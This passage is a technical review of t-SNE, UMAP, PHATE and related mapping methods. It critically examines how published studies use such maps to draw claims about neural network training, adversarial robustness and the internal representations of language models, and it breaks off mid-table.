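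The links from i to j and from j to i can have different weights a and b, and UMAP combines them as a + b − ab. Weights of 0.54 and 0.30 give 0.68. If we call the combined weight vᵢⱼ and the similarity on the map wᵢⱼ, UMAP's stated objective is to minimise the cross-entropy

−Σ [vᵢⱼ log wᵢⱼ + (1 − vᵢⱼ) log(1 − wᵢⱼ)]

The first term pulls linked points together, and the second pushes unlinked points apart. Computing the second term in full would take too long because it covers nearly every pair in the dataset, so UMAP uses negative sampling. Each time it pulls two linked points together, it also picks a few random points (five by default) and pushes one of the linked points away from them. UMAP has no equivalent of t-SNE's Z.

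UMAP users mostly adjust two settings. The first, `n_neighbors`, sets k, the number of nearest neighbors used to build the graph, and defaults to 15. McInnes and colleagues describe it as the scale at which UMAP treats the manifold as roughly flat. Small values preserve fine detail but can split the data into many small pieces and make sampling noise look like structure. Large values show the broad shape but average out the detail.

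The second, `min_dist`, sets how tightly points can pack on the map, so the tightness of a cluster is partly the user's choice. Two points a distance dᵢⱼ apart on the map have similarity wᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + a dᵢⱼ²ᵇ). UMAP fits a and b so that this curve stays close to 1 up to `min_dist` and then falls. Moving linked points closer than `min_dist` therefore barely increases their similarity. The setting doesn't affect the graph, and McInnes and colleagues call it "essentially aesthetic".

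McInnes and colleagues also warn that UMAP's approximations can give poor maps of datasets with fewer than 500 points. Neural network researchers who plot averages, such as one vector per role or per training dataset, can easily have fewer points than that.

### Attraction and repulsion

t-SNE and UMAP look unrelated on paper, but both reduce to a pull between neighbours and a push between all points. Böhm and colleagues wrote the two sets of forces in the same notation. In t-SNE, the force on point i combines

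- an attraction, the sum over j of vᵢⱼwᵢⱼ(yⱼ − yᵢ), and
- a repulsion, the sum over j of (n/Z)wᵢⱼ²(yᵢ − yⱼ),

where yᵢ is the position of point i on the map. For t-SNE, vᵢⱼ is n times pᵢⱼ. UMAP's forces are nearly the same, except that its stated objective has a factor of 1 in place of n/Z. The two methods also compute their affinities differently and use slightly different curves on the map, but when Böhm and colleagues replaced these parts with simpler ones, the maps hardly changed. The balance between the two forces was the difference that mattered.

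They varied the balance between attraction and repulsion in t-SNE by keeping the exaggeration on for the whole run. On 70,000 handwritten digits, ordinary t-SNE (an exaggeration factor of 1) drew ten clusters with little space between them. A factor of 4 shrank the clusters, widened the gaps and brought similar digits together, with 4, 7 and 9 in one group and 3, 5 and 8 in another. At a factor of 30, all the clusters joined up. At still higher values, the map approached that of Laplacian eigenmaps, an older method that makes the links of the neighbour graph as short as possible while holding the overall spread of the points fixed. There the 4s, 7s and 9s lay on top of one another.

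UMAP's map closely resembled the t-SNE map with an exaggeration factor of about 4. The same was true of the other datasets tested, which included images, single cells and a simulated dataset. This is surprising, since UMAP's stated repulsion is far stronger than t-SNE's. On the digits, the repulsion factor at the end of the run was about 0.01 for ordinary t-SNE and 0.0001 for t-SNE with an exaggeration factor of 4, compared with UMAP's nominal 1.

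Negative sampling explains the mismatch. With 70,000 points and 15 neighbours each, the full objective has thousands of repulsive terms for every attractive one, but UMAP samples only five. When Böhm and colleagues included all the repulsive terms, they had to reduce the weight on repulsion to 0.0001 to reproduce the usual UMAP map. With a weight of 0.01 the map resembled t-SNE, and with a weight of 1 repulsion dominated the map. They conclude that UMAP's compact clusters are a lucky side effect of negative sampling, which was adopted for speed, and that optimizing the stated objective would give much worse maps.

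*From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (Damrich, Böhm and colleagues, 2022) gives the theory behind this. For n points, t-SNE's Z adjusts to the map and usually ends up between 50n and 100n. Negative sampling in effect replaces Z with a fixed constant, the number of pairs divided by the number of negative samples. For 70,000 points and five samples, that is about 7,000n. Similarities on the map have to be much larger to match this larger constant, so neighbours move much closer together. For 5,000 points the constant is only about 500n, so the theory predicts that t-SNE and UMAP differ less on small datasets. The proof assumes that the map can match the affinities perfectly, which no flat map of real data can do. Still, when Damrich and colleagues varied the constant on the digit images, the maps changed as predicted.

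Increasing the attraction in t-SNE can reveal continuous structure, but it can also hide clusters and lose local detail. Böhm and colleagues simulated 20 round clouds of points in 50 dimensions, evenly spaced along a line so that only a few links joined each cloud to the next. Starting from random positions, ordinary t-SNE drew 20 separate clusters and lost the line, while t-SNE with an attraction factor of 30 recovered the line but made the clusters almost invisible. On the digits, ordinary t-SNE kept 34% of each point's 15 nearest neighbours, compared with 12% at a factor of 4 and 6% at a factor of 30.

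The forces depend only on the neighbour graph, so I expect the same trade-off for network representations, although these tests used images, cells and simulated data. A set of prompts that varies gradually could look like islands under t-SNE and like a band under stronger attraction. Damrich and colleagues recommend drawing several maps along the spectrum, which protects against reading too much into one of them. PHATE has no obvious place on this spectrum because it gives each pair of points a target distance instead of balancing attraction against repulsion. Böhm and colleagues mention it as a method that may behave differently.

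### Where the points start

Only neighbours attract each other. In t-SNE, the attraction between two neighbours a distance d apart on the map is proportional to d/(1 + d²), which falls from 0.5 at d = 1 to 0.05 at d = 20. If a cluster or path splits early in the run, little force pulls the pieces back together. The final large-scale layout therefore depends heavily on the points' starting positions.

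Kobak and Linderman (2021), in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, ran both methods on 7,000 points from a slightly noisy circle. Starting from random positions, t-SNE produced a knot and UMAP produced a tangled web with several tears. Both produced a circle when t-SNE started from a PCA map and UMAP started from Laplacian eigenmaps.

Becht and colleagues concluded from a study of single-cell data that UMAP preserves global structure better than t-SNE. The t-SNE programs in that study started from random positions, while UMAP started from Laplacian eigenmaps. In response, Kobak and Linderman reran the comparison on the same three datasets with both kinds of start. They measured how well distances on the map correlated with distances in the original space, and how well maps of random subsets agreed with the map of the full dataset.

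| Method and start | Correlation of distances | Agreement between subsets and full dataset |
|---|---|---|
| UMAP, Laplacian eigenmaps | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.49 to 0.98 |
| t-SNE, PCA | 0.28 to 0.66 | 0.92 to 0.98 |
| UMAP, random | 0.14 to 0.41 | 0.21 to 0.24 |
| t-SNE, random | 0.18 to 0.36 | 0.06 to 0.33 |

Initialization mattered far more than the choice of method. Even an informed initialization doesn't guarantee that the map preserves distances well, since on one of the datasets the correlation between distances in the data and in the map was only about 0.3 for both methods.

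When t-SNE starts from PCA, the broad arrangement of its map comes largely from PCA and has the same faults. In a language model layer dominated by massive activations, t-SNE would start from a map that mostly separates outlier tokens from the rest. Researchers who interpret the relative positions of clusters should report how they initialised the map and check that the positions stay similar with a different initialisation. PHATE's MDS step also needs a starting arrangement, but the stress it minimises includes distant pairs as well as near ones, so the objective constrains the broad layout.

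### Diffusion maps

Diffusion maps use the same kind of random walk as PHATE. Let ψ₁, ψ₂, … be the eigenvectors of the diffusion operator, ordered by their eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … and leaving out the constant eigenvector, whose eigenvalue is 1. The coordinates of a point x are

(λ₁ᵗψ₁(x), λ₂ᵗψ₂(x), λ₃ᵗψ₃(x), …)

For n points there are n − 1 of these coordinates. If we keep all of them, the Euclidean distance between two points equals their diffusion distance, provided each term in the diffusion distance is divided by a measure of the local density, but a flat map keeps only two. Changing the diffusion time t has less effect than in PHATE. Every power of the operator has the same eigenvectors, so on a plot of two fixed coordinates, changing t only stretches or shrinks the axes.

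The four points on a line from the PHATE example show how structure spreads over several coordinates. At t = 2, the first two coordinates are (0.93, 0.28) for A, (0.40, −0.22) for B, (−0.40, −0.22) for C and (−0.93, 0.28) for D. The first coordinate alone puts the points in order. The second separates the two ends from the middle, which bends the line into an arch.

Branches need more coordinates still. Imagine five equally long arms that meet at a centre. The patterns that fade most slowly are contrasts between arms, and it takes four independent contrasts to tell five arms apart. One coordinate might contrast the first arm with the second, and another the third with the fourth. A plot of those two would show four arms, with every point of the fifth sitting at the centre. The overlapping 4s, 7s and 9s on the Laplacian eigenmaps plot had the same cause, and Böhm and colleagues could separate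 them only with later eigenvectors. (With the same affinities, Laplacian eigenmaps and diffusion maps use the same eigenvectors and differ only in how they scale them.)

This problem led PHATE's developers to use MDS instead. The tips of the five arms are all equally far from one another. No flat map can reproduce these equal distances, but MDS can still spread the arms out around the centre.

Van der Maaten and Hinton criticise diffusion maps for giving much more importance to large diffusion distances than to small ones, and for having no natural way to choose the diffusion time t. PHATE addresses the second criticism by using an entropy rule to choose t. The first criticism partly applies to PHATE, since metric MDS also gives more weight to large distances. However, PHATE's logarithm changes which distances are large.

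### Other methods and a comparison

TriMap (2019) uses triplets of points and tries to keep the first point closer to the second than to the third. PaCMAP (2021) uses near, mid-near and far pairs, and changes their weights during the run so that the broad layout forms before the local detail. LocalMAP, a later variant of PaCMAP, revises the neighbour graph during the run, removing links that appear false so that clusters separate more clearly.

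| Method | What the objective rewards | What it leaves largely unconstrained | Settings that matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-SNE | Keeping each point's nearest neighbours close on the map | Gap size, original cluster size and density, global position of clusters | Perplexity, initialisation, exaggeration |
| UMAP | Keeping linked points close and randomly chosen points apart | Gap size, original cluster size and density, global position of clusters | `n_neighbors`, `min_dist`, initialisation, number of negative samples |
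| Laplacian eigenmaps | Short links, with the overall spread held fixed | Detail within clusters, and groups that only later eigenvectors separate | Number of neighbours, choice of eigenvectors |
| Diffusion maps | Matching diffusion distances, mainly the large ones | Small distances, and branches or clusters that the plotted eigenvectors miss | Kernel bandwidth, choice of eigenvectors |
| PHATE | Matching the potential distances between all pairs | Gap size between disconnected groups, original cluster size and density, fine detail within clusters | k, t, α |

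## What have PHATE maps shown about networks during training?

A map of a finished network doesn't show how training changed it, so Gigante, Krishnaswamy and colleagues adapted PHATE to draw the whole course of training in one picture (*Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks*, 2019). Their method, Multislice PHATE (M-PHATE), changes only how PHATE computes affinities. Later researchers extended it to recurrent networks and to networks under attack. All the networks in these studies are small, with at most 800 hidden units.

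### How M-PHATE joins the epochs

Each point on an M-PHATE map is one hidden unit at one epoch (a full pass through the training data). The researcher picks a sample of p inputs and records every unit's activation on each input after every epoch. A network with m units trained for n epochs gives n × m points, each described by p activations. Units from different layers can share a map because they all respond to the same p inputs.

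M-PHATE then normalises each unit's activations at each epoch by subtracting their mean over the inputs and dividing by their standard deviation. Gigante and colleagues do this because a unit's bias, a constant that the network adds to its activation whatever the input, would otherwise dominate the variation. They also do it because the size of an activation means little by itself, since the next layer can multiply it by any weight.

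After this step, the squared distance between two units is 2p(1 − r), where p is the number of inputs and r is the correlation between the units' responses. With 100 inputs, units with a correlation of 0.9 are 4.5 apart, uncorrelated units are 14.1 apart, and units with exactly opposite responses are 20 apart. Treating opposite units as the farthest apart is debatable, because the next layer can flip a sign as easily as it can rescale an activation. The normalisation also magnifies tiny fluctuations in units that barely respond to anything.

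M-PHATE links units from the same epoch with PHATE's α-decaying kernel, counting only those units as neighbours. Gigante and colleagues set k = 2 and α = 5, so the affinity falls to 0.0005 at a distance of 1.5 bandwidths.

Across epochs, M-PHATE links each unit only to itself. The affinity is exp(−(d/ε)²), where d is how much the unit's responses changed between the two epochs and ε is the average distance from a unit at one epoch to its 25th-nearest epoch. If a unit's responses drift steadily in a straight line, its 25th-nearest epoch is 13 epochs away, so its affinity is 0.99 to the next epoch, 0.37 to the epoch 13 later and 0.02 to the epoch 26 later. Because ε is the same for all units and epochs, a unit that suddenly changes as much in one epoch as it usually does in 26 also has an affinity of only 0.02 to the next epoch, and the map can show a jump. Otherwise these links keep a unit's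 successive positions close together on the map, so the method itself partly causes the smooth paths.

All other affinities are zero. For example, unit A at epoch 1 links to unit B at epoch 1 and to itself at epoch 2, but not to B at epoch 2, so a random walk needs at least two steps to get there. Gigante and colleagues call this a multislice graph, with one slice per epoch. M-PHATE makes the affinity matrix symmetric by averaging it with its transpose, and PHATE builds its diffusion operator from the result. The rest is ordinary PHATE, with t chosen automatically, 3,000 landmarks and γ = 0, which replaces the default logarithm with a square root.

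### The first maps

Gigante and colleagues first mapped a network with three layers of 64 units. It was trained for 300 epochs to classify the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset and reached 96% validation accuracy. On the map, the units make large jumps in the early epochs and smaller ones later. Towards the end of training, units that respond most to the same digit gather, often from different layers.

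To check the map, they counted how many of each point's nearest neighbours in the original space were still its nearest neighbours on the map. M-PHATE kept 26% of each unit's ten nearest neighbours among units at the same epoch. Random placement would keep about 5%, since there were 191 other units. Ordinary PHATE, run on the same points without the multislice graph, also kept about 5%. When the neighbours were the same unit at other epochs, M-PHATE kept 95%. The map therefore shows how one unit changed much more reliably than it shows which units resemble each other.

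How fast the units moved on the map also correlated with how fast the validation loss changed, with a rank correlation of 0.81. Multislice versions of the other methods reached at most 0.61. This checks the map against something measured outside it, although researchers could compute the units' speeds directly from the activations.

### Forgetting

A network that learns one task after another often gets worse at the earlier ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Gigante and colleagues studied it in networks with two layers of 400 units, using Split MNIST, which divides the ten digits into five tasks of two digits each. They compared two optimisers, Adagrad and Adam, with Naive Rehearsal, which replays a few stored examples from earlier tasks. They also varied the output layer. In task learning, each pair of digits has its own two outputs. In domain learning, all the pairs share two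 outputs. In class learning, the network must choose among all ten digits without being told the current task.

In the maps of networks trained with Adam, the structure tended to collapse when the task changed. Gigante and colleagues also noticed that units' paths crossed more often when validation loss rose, which they interpreted as units changing their function. To measure the disruption, they clustered the units by map position before and after each switch and compared the groupings using the adjusted Rand index (ARI). The ARI is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for agreement no better than chance.

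| Scenario | Training scheme | Final validation loss | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Rehearsal | 0.047 | 0.741 |
| Task | Adagrad | 0.104 | 0.772 |
| Task | Adam | 0.042 | 0.716 |
| Domain | Rehearsal | 0.709 | 0.719 |
| Domain | Adagrad | 0.462 | 0.768 |
| Domain | Adam | 1.062 | 0.740 |
| Class | Rehearsal | 2.904 | 0.614 |
| Class | Adagrad | 1.884 | 0.632 |
| Class | Adam | 4.156 | 0.466 |

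Across these nine combinations, a higher ARI goes with a lower loss (correlation −0.94). But the correlation comes almost entirely from the three class-learning rows. Across the other six it is about −0.1, and Adam in task learning has the lowest loss in the table even though its ARI is the lowest in that scenario. The losses also aren't comparable across scenarios. With the usual cross-entropy loss, assigning equal probability to every class gives a loss of 0.69 with two classes and 2.30 with ten, so class learning would have higher losses even without forgetting.

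In class learning, the order does match the claim. The final version of the paper also replicates the overall pattern on CIFAR10, a dataset of small colour photographs, with a similarly strong correlation (0.86). Gigante and colleagues didn't test the proposed mechanism, for example by preventing units from changing function and measuring whether the network forgot less. And since the clusters come from map positions, the ARI can't show whether the units regrouped in the original space.

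### Memorising and generalising

In a second experiment, Gigante and colleagues compared eight networks with three layers of 128 units, each trained for 300 epochs. Some had a regulariser, a change to training that discourages overfitting. The regularisers were dropout, which switches off random units during training, and L1 and L2 penalties, which discourage large weights or large activations. Two of the other networks were given random labels or images of random pixels, so they could succeed only by memorising.

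They measured memorisation as the gap between validation and training loss, and added up the variance of the map's points over all epochs.

| Network | Loss gap | Variance on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | −0.09 | 382 |
| L1 penalty on weights | 0.02 | 141 |
| L2 penalty on weights | 0.03 | 50 |
| No regulariser | 0.04 | 46 |
| L1 penalty on activations | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| L2 penalty on activations | 0.12 | 0.15 |
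| Random labels | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Random pixels | 0.92 | 0.03 |

The rank correlation is −0.98, and it was similarly strong (0.97) in the CIFAR10 version of the experiment. The networks fall into two groups, four with small gaps and wide maps and four with larger gaps and narrow maps. The order within each group is less certain. When Gigante and colleagues repeated the experiment with maps of training images only, the correlation was still −0.95, but the variance for dropout fell from 382 to 59, and the L1 weight penalty had the highest variance, at 77. The variances also partly reflect t, which was set automatically for each map, because a larger t shrinks every potential distance.

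Repeating the analysis with training images supports the study's most practical claim, that a map can indicate poor generalisation without validation data. However, the study did not use the variance to predict a new network's generalisation gap.

Their explanation of the narrow maps is also untested. They suggest that a network that memorises random labels has units that each respond to very few images, so the units look alike. After normalisation, however, two such units that respond to different images are nearly uncorrelated, and so far apart. PHATE could still draw a narrow map of these units. If they are all about equally far apart, each unit's bandwidth is wide enough to include nearly all the others, and the random walk spreads over them as fast as if they were close together. Computing the average correlation between units from their activations would show whether they are alike.

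The network trained with dropout had the widest map. Gigante and colleagues propose that its units diverge because each one misses some of the training updates that the others receive. They based this idea on the map and present no experiment to test it.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a hidden state forward, so each unit has a different activation at every time step. Xie, Voinov and colleagues (2026), in *Multiway Multislice PHATE*, added time steps to the multislice graph. Each point on their MM-PHATE maps is one unit at one time step in one epoch. Units link to one another only within the same time step and epoch. Each unit also links to itself at every other time step and epoch, and these links all use the same bandwidth.

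A network with 20 units, 600 time steps and 200 epochs produces 2.4 million points, so Xie and colleagues map only a subset of the epochs and time steps.

The first test of MM-PHATE used simulated units with known behaviour. In a Hopf bifurcation, a system spirals into a resting point while a control parameter μ is negative, and settles into a circular orbit of radius √μ once μ is positive. Over the epochs, μ rose from −1 to 2 for six units and stayed at −1 for four others. MM-PHATE placed the epochs after μ became positive on one shared loop, whereas PCA, t-SNE and UMAP mostly showed the orbit growing. MM-PHATE's insensitivity to this growth is at least partly a result of its normalisation, which discards each unit's scale at every step.

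Xie and colleagues then compared the Hopf system with a pitchfork bifurcation, in which one resting point splits into two. MM-PHATE separated the two systems, even after a smooth warp distorted the coordinates of both. But it also separated two groups of units with identical Hopf dynamics when only one group was warped. Separate groups on an MM-PHATE map may therefore follow the same dynamics, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't invariant to warping.

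### Checks on a trained recurrent network

The main real example is a 20-unit LSTM, a common type of recurrent network. It learned to use recordings of a monkey's neurons to classify which of eight directions the monkey was reaching in, with 74% validation accuracy. The MM-PHATE map kept 62% of each unit's five nearest neighbors at the same time step and epoch, compared with 44% for t-SNE and 29% for UMAP. Random placement would keep 26%.

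Xie and colleagues used an estimate of entropy to measure how widely the 20 units spread on the map at each time step and epoch. Between epochs 30 and 50, the spread fell for early time steps and rose for late ones. After about epoch 90, when the network began to overfit, the spread kept growing for early steps and shrank for late ones. They took this to mean that useful information was collecting in the later steps while the early steps filled with irrelevant variation.

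They then tested that interpretation without the map, in three ways:

- **Linear probes**, simple classifiers that try to read the reach direction from the hidden state, did better on late time steps. On early steps, their test accuracy peaked around epochs 50 to 60 and then fell.
- **Mutual information** between the hidden state and the direction was higher at late steps throughout training.
- **Masking** part of the input showed that the network needed the whole sequence. With only the early or only the late part, accuracy ended at a similar moderate level, well below that of the intact network.

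This is the strongest case in which a pattern on a PHATE map of a network led to a claim that independent measurements then supported. The probes and mutual information were needed to interpret the spread, which grew with useful information at late steps but with irrelevant variation at early ones.

In a related test, Xie and colleagues measured how much each unit's position on the map varied across time steps and divided the units into groups of 12 and 8 accordingly. They built a smaller network from each group, and the one whose units varied more was much more accurate. So the map-based grouping predicted which units mattered for the task. A comparison with random groups of the same sizes would show how much of the difference in accuracy comes from the grouping.

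A second LSTM, with 30 units, learned to recognise six activities, such as walking and sitting, from smartphone sensors. On its map, the direction of movement through the time steps reversed around epoch 7, just as accuracy rose sharply. Later in training, the spread at late time steps fell while validation accuracy improved. Both patterns come from map coordinates. Xie and colleagues support them mainly by comparing their timing with changes in accuracy, which is weaker evidence than the probes provide for the first network.

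### Mapping inputs under attack

Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, used M-PHATE to map test images instead of hidden units. An adversarial attack makes a small change to an input so that the network misclassifies it, and adversarial training means training the network on such altered inputs. Ismalej and colleagues trained 45 small networks this way on MNIST, using three kinds of attack at five strengths, plus three ordinary networks for comparison.

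All three attacks follow the gradient, the direction of change in the image that raises the loss fastest. FGSM (the fast gradient sign method) changes every pixel by the same amount, ε. The ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ attacks change each pixel in proportion to its gradient. The ℓ₂ attack scales the whole change to length ε, while the ℓ∞ attack scales it so that the largest change to any pixel is ε.

The first set of maps by Ismalej and colleagues follows 1,000 test images through 50 epochs, with separate maps for the hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. Each map therefore has 50,000 points, and links across epochs connect points for the same image. The researchers observe that adversarially trained networks become unstable at earlier epochs, and that paths in the 64-unit layer are harder to follow. They judged both by eye and did not test them with measurements.

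A second set of maps compares clean and attacked images in the 64-unit layer after training. These maps have two slices, one for clean images and one for attacked images, and link each image to its attacked version. Most of the paper's numbers come from the maps' three-dimensional coordinates. One is the average distance between an image and its attacked version, relative to the typical distance between clean images. Another measure, neighbour recovery, is the share of attacked images whose clean original is among their ten nearest clean neighbours. A third, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), measures how much the distributions of clean and attacked points differ.

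These figures can't reliably show how far an attack moved the representations, because the links between slices have a bandwidth equal to the mean distance between an image and its attacked version. A pair at that distance gets an affinity of 0.37 whether the attack moved the representations a little or a lot. If an attack shifted all 1,000 representations by the same vector, the graph would be the same whatever the size of the shift.

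The paper's main finding is that ranking the defences by accuracy can give the opposite order to ranking them by geometry. When each network faced the attack it had trained on, the ℓ∞-trained networks lost the least accuracy, but on the maps they had the largest displacement and the lowest neighbour recovery of the three defences at the three highest strengths.

The accuracy figures, which don't depend on any map, largely explain the conflict: the ℓ∞ attack is weaker than FGSM. At the middle strength, it lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, while FGSM with the same ε lowered it by 23.2. When all the networks faced the same attack, the ℓ∞-trained ones lost the most accuracy of the three defences at every strength except the lowest. This supports the map's indication that ℓ∞ training is the weakest defence.

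An appendix repeats the geometric measures in the original 64 dimensions, where some results change. With ordinary networks under FGSM at the second-highest strength, 87% of attacked images still had their clean original among their ten nearest neighbours, compared with 25% on the map. Most of the apparent loss of neighbours came from the reduction to three dimensions. The MMD ranking can also reverse, as it does under the ℓ₂ attack at the highest strength:

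| Training attack | MMD² in the original space | MMD² on the map |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0089 | 0.0076 |
| ℓ₂ | 0.0072 | 0.0076 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.0065 | 0.0140 |

The ℓ∞-trained networks changed least in the original space but most on the map. Under an FGSM attack of the same strength, they changed most in the original space too (0.0171, compared with 0.0091 for FGSM training and 0.0146 for ℓ₂ training). The claim that ℓ∞ training always ranks last geometrically therefore depends on the map, but the narrower claim that it ranks last under FGSM attacks also holds in the original space.

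## What have maps of trained language models been used to claim?

Trained language models are far larger than the networks in the M-PHATE studies, and researchers map them for different reasons. Some papers use a map as the main evidence that a model organises words or languages in a certain way. Others rely on classifiers and experiments, and add a map as an illustration. In work on learned features, researchers mostly use the map to browse the features.

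### Words, branches and number spirals

Gong (2026), in *Geometric Patterns of Meaning*, used PHATE to map words, characters and numbers in several languages. The mapped vectors are the final outputs of embedding models, which are networks trained to turn a whole text into one vector so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The main maps use Qwen3-0.6B, a 600-million-parameter model, and the dataset has 1,260 English, Chinese and German words plus 150 emoji. The PHATE settings are k = 10, α = 10 and t = 20. Moon and colleagues recommend the same α but a k about half as large.

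On the maps, family terms, animals and body parts form clusters, and a branch runs from "work" through "worker" to "workplace". The powers of ten, from 1 to 1,000,000,000, follow a spiral, while words such as "subtraction" and "multiplication" cluster like ordinary vocabulary. Gong explains the spiral as clustering and branching acting together. Another map shows six writing systems, with Latin letters packed together, Chinese characters spread out and Korean letters along a line. Gong attributes the line to the deliberate design of the Korean alphabet in 1443.

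Spelling could explain some of this. "Work", "worker" and "workplace" share letters as well as meaning, and each power of ten is the previous one with another zero. One could separate the effects of spelling and meaning by checking whether "worker" is closer to "employee" or to "workplace" in the original space. PHATE itself can also produce a curve. It bent four evenly spaced points on a line into an arc.

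Gong takes the similarity of the English, Chinese and German maps as a sign of "cognitive universals rather than artifacts". But one multilingual model produced the vectors for all three maps, and the core word lists cover the same topics in each language. Developers of such models want translations to have similar vectors, so the maps should look alike whether or not human minds share the pattern.

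Gong used a different model, Sentence-BERT, for Chinese radicals, the components that make up characters. The radicals with no meaning of their own collapsed into two dots, which Gong interprets as a failure to distinguish structure from meaning. Dots that tight suggest nearly identical vectors, and measuring a few distances in the original space would show whether they are. If the model's tokenizer replaces these rare characters with the same placeholder, the collapse reflects a gap in the vocabulary and is little evidence of how the model represents structure.

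### Twelve methods and twelve models, judged by eye

Gong chose PHATE after comparing 12 mapping methods on the word data. The comparison consists of 12 pictures and a table of written judgements, with no scores. Six of the judgements are paraphrased below.

| Method | Judgement |
|---|---|
| PHATE | Clear clusters and coherent branches |
| TriMap | Second best, but family terms are scattered |
| t-SNE | Excellent tight clusters, but global structure is lost |
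| UMAP | One massive central cluster with little structure inside |
| PCA | Words spread out uniformly |
| LLE, an older neighbour-based method | Most words squeezed into a line |

The paper's judgements aren't always consistent. In the table, it criticizes UMAP for drawing a single central cluster, but in the accompanying text it criticizes UMAP for creating artificial separations between related topics. It also gives settings only for PHATE, although settings and starting positions can completely change a t-SNE or UMAP map.

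Gong chooses PHATE because its map shows both clusters and branches, and then reports these as findings about language. A method that drew branches in any dataset would also meet this criterion. To show that PHATE is the most faithful method, Gong would need to measure how well each map preserves something known about the original space, such as each word's nearest neighbours.

The comparison of 12 embedding models works the same way. Each model gets a rating such as "Excellent", "Good" or "Failed" for clustering and another for branching. Qwen3-0.6B gets "Excellent" for both, while the larger Qwen3-4B gets "Good" and "Moderate", partly because its map is compressed towards the centre. Gong concludes that more parameters don't guarantee better geometry. But if all the maps use t = 20, a model whose graph lets the random walk spread faster will also look more compressed. Gong could test the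 ratings against the models' scores on standard embedding benchmarks, which don't depend on any map.

The paper states three limits. Geometric details "vary by architecture", and the main analysis uses only one model. Two-dimensional PHATE maps are "shadows" of the full space, "necessarily losing some semantic structure". The data cover only two language families, with about 400 core words per dataset, so "broader claims require validation across additional families". These limits are fair, but they are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion, which calls the patterns universal and PHATE essential for validating multilingual embeddings. The maps are better treated as a source of hypotheses, and the number spiral is an interesting one.

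### Token position, layers and components

Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, mapped vectors from inside GPT-2 and LLaMa-7B as the models read books published before 1919. They used 128 passages of 1,024 tokens for GPT-2 and 64 passages of 2,048 tokens for LLaMa. (The paper names GPT-2 Large, but the 12 blocks it describes match the smallest GPT-2, since the Large version has 36.)

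Each block of these models has an attention component, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. Ning and colleagues recorded six vectors per token in every block, including the attention and MLP outputs before they were added to the residual stream.

Ning and colleagues measured the lengths of the full vectors, rather than relying on a map, and found that in the middle layers the first token's vector is far longer than the others. They then fed every token in the vocabulary to the models on its own. In LLaMa, the vast majority produced a very long vector, so the effect isn't limited to the special marker that normally opens a text. Such vectors can dominate a PCA map, as Delisle and Tan's results also imply, so Ning and colleagues either left out the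 first token or scaled all vectors to length 1.

With the vectors scaled this way, PCA maps of both models show a steady progression from layer to layer. Some progression is bound to appear in the residual stream, because each block adds to the total from the block before.

To study token position, Ning and colleagues averaged the vectors over passages and middle layers, leaving one point per position. They chose PCA because UMAP doesn't reliably preserve geometric shapes, and plotted all 15 pairs of the first six principal components. The GPT-2 points trace a helix, and all 15 plots show a clear pattern. There is also strong evidence for the helix beyond these plots, because GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to its input, and earlier researchers had already found a helix in those vectors.

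LLaMa encodes relative position through rotations inside the attention component, rather than with position vectors of this sort. Its map shows a long tail of early positions that leads into a dense cloud of later ones, and the pattern disappears in the later components. Ning and colleagues say they can't determine from the maps whether the rotations cause this pattern. The average vectors might converge simply because later tokens have more text before them.

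The paper's main new claim is that attention and MLP outputs occupy separate regions in the middle blocks. PCA and UMAP both show this for both models. The UMAP maps used cosine distance and were fitted to 100,000 randomly chosen vectors, and 500,000 others were then placed on them. After a reviewer asked about stability, the UMAP runs were repeated, and the separation appeared every time. Agreement between two very different methods makes an artefact unlikely. A classifier trained on some blocks and tested on others would show how cleanly the two kinds of output separate in the original space, and whether the same difference holds throughout the model.

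The repeated runs also produced some LLaMa maps in which a few distant outliers squeezed all the other points into a small area. Ning and colleagues looked for the outliers from one run in 15 of the passages and found them in only two. One passage had 137, all from the attention output of block 19 and nearly all at a vertical-bar character. The other had a single outlier among 90,068 vectors, from the MLP output of block 20 at the full stop after "Russian Pancakes".

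On the map, the pancake outlier practically overlapped with the vertical-bar outliers, but this didn't mean that their vectors were similar. In the space from which UMAP drew the map, its cosine similarity to one of them was only about 0.08, while the vertical-bar outliers had similarities of about 0.9 to one another. Fitting the map to 500,000 vectors instead of 100,000 made extreme outliers appear nearly every time, and a full day of adjusting the settings didn't get rid of them. The broad separation remained throughout.

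### Languages that mix in the middle layers

Researchers often claim that the middle layers of multilingual models represent meaning independently of language. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) supports this claim with PCA, t-SNE and UMAP maps of hidden states for the same dataset in different languages. The points cluster by language in the layers nearest the input and output, but the languages mix in the middle layers, which the paper interprets as a sign of more universal semantic representations.

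Three methods give the same result here too, but mixing on a map isn't enough to support the conclusion. Languages can overlap on a map and still be easy to tell apart in the original space, as a classifier could with the overlapping clouds in *Fresh in memory*. Mixing also doesn't show that sentences with the same meaning are close together, because the points could mix at random. A researcher could test both parts of the claim directly by training a classifier to identify the language at each layer and by counting how often a sentence's nearest neighbour in another language is its translation.

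### A study that puts the map in the appendix

Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui (2026) relied much less on a map in *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions*. They asked whether the framing of a mental-health concern changes how a chat model responds. They wrote 653 concerns in six versions each: one plain and five with different framings, such as a clinical record or a request made in an institutional setting. They gave these to seven models with roughly 0.5 to 9 billion parameters and labelled each response as restrained or as reading too much into the user's words.

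In a regression across all the models, framing the concern as documentation multiplied the odds of an over-interpreting response by about six, while institutional framing had no significant effect.

For the internal analysis, Bedoui and colleagues took the vector of the last token of each response at every layer and trained a linear probe to predict the response's label. In the hardest test, they trained the probe on five versions of the prompts and tested it on the sixth. The table gives balanced accuracy; random guessing would give 0.5.

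| Classifier | Balanced accuracy across models |
|---|---|
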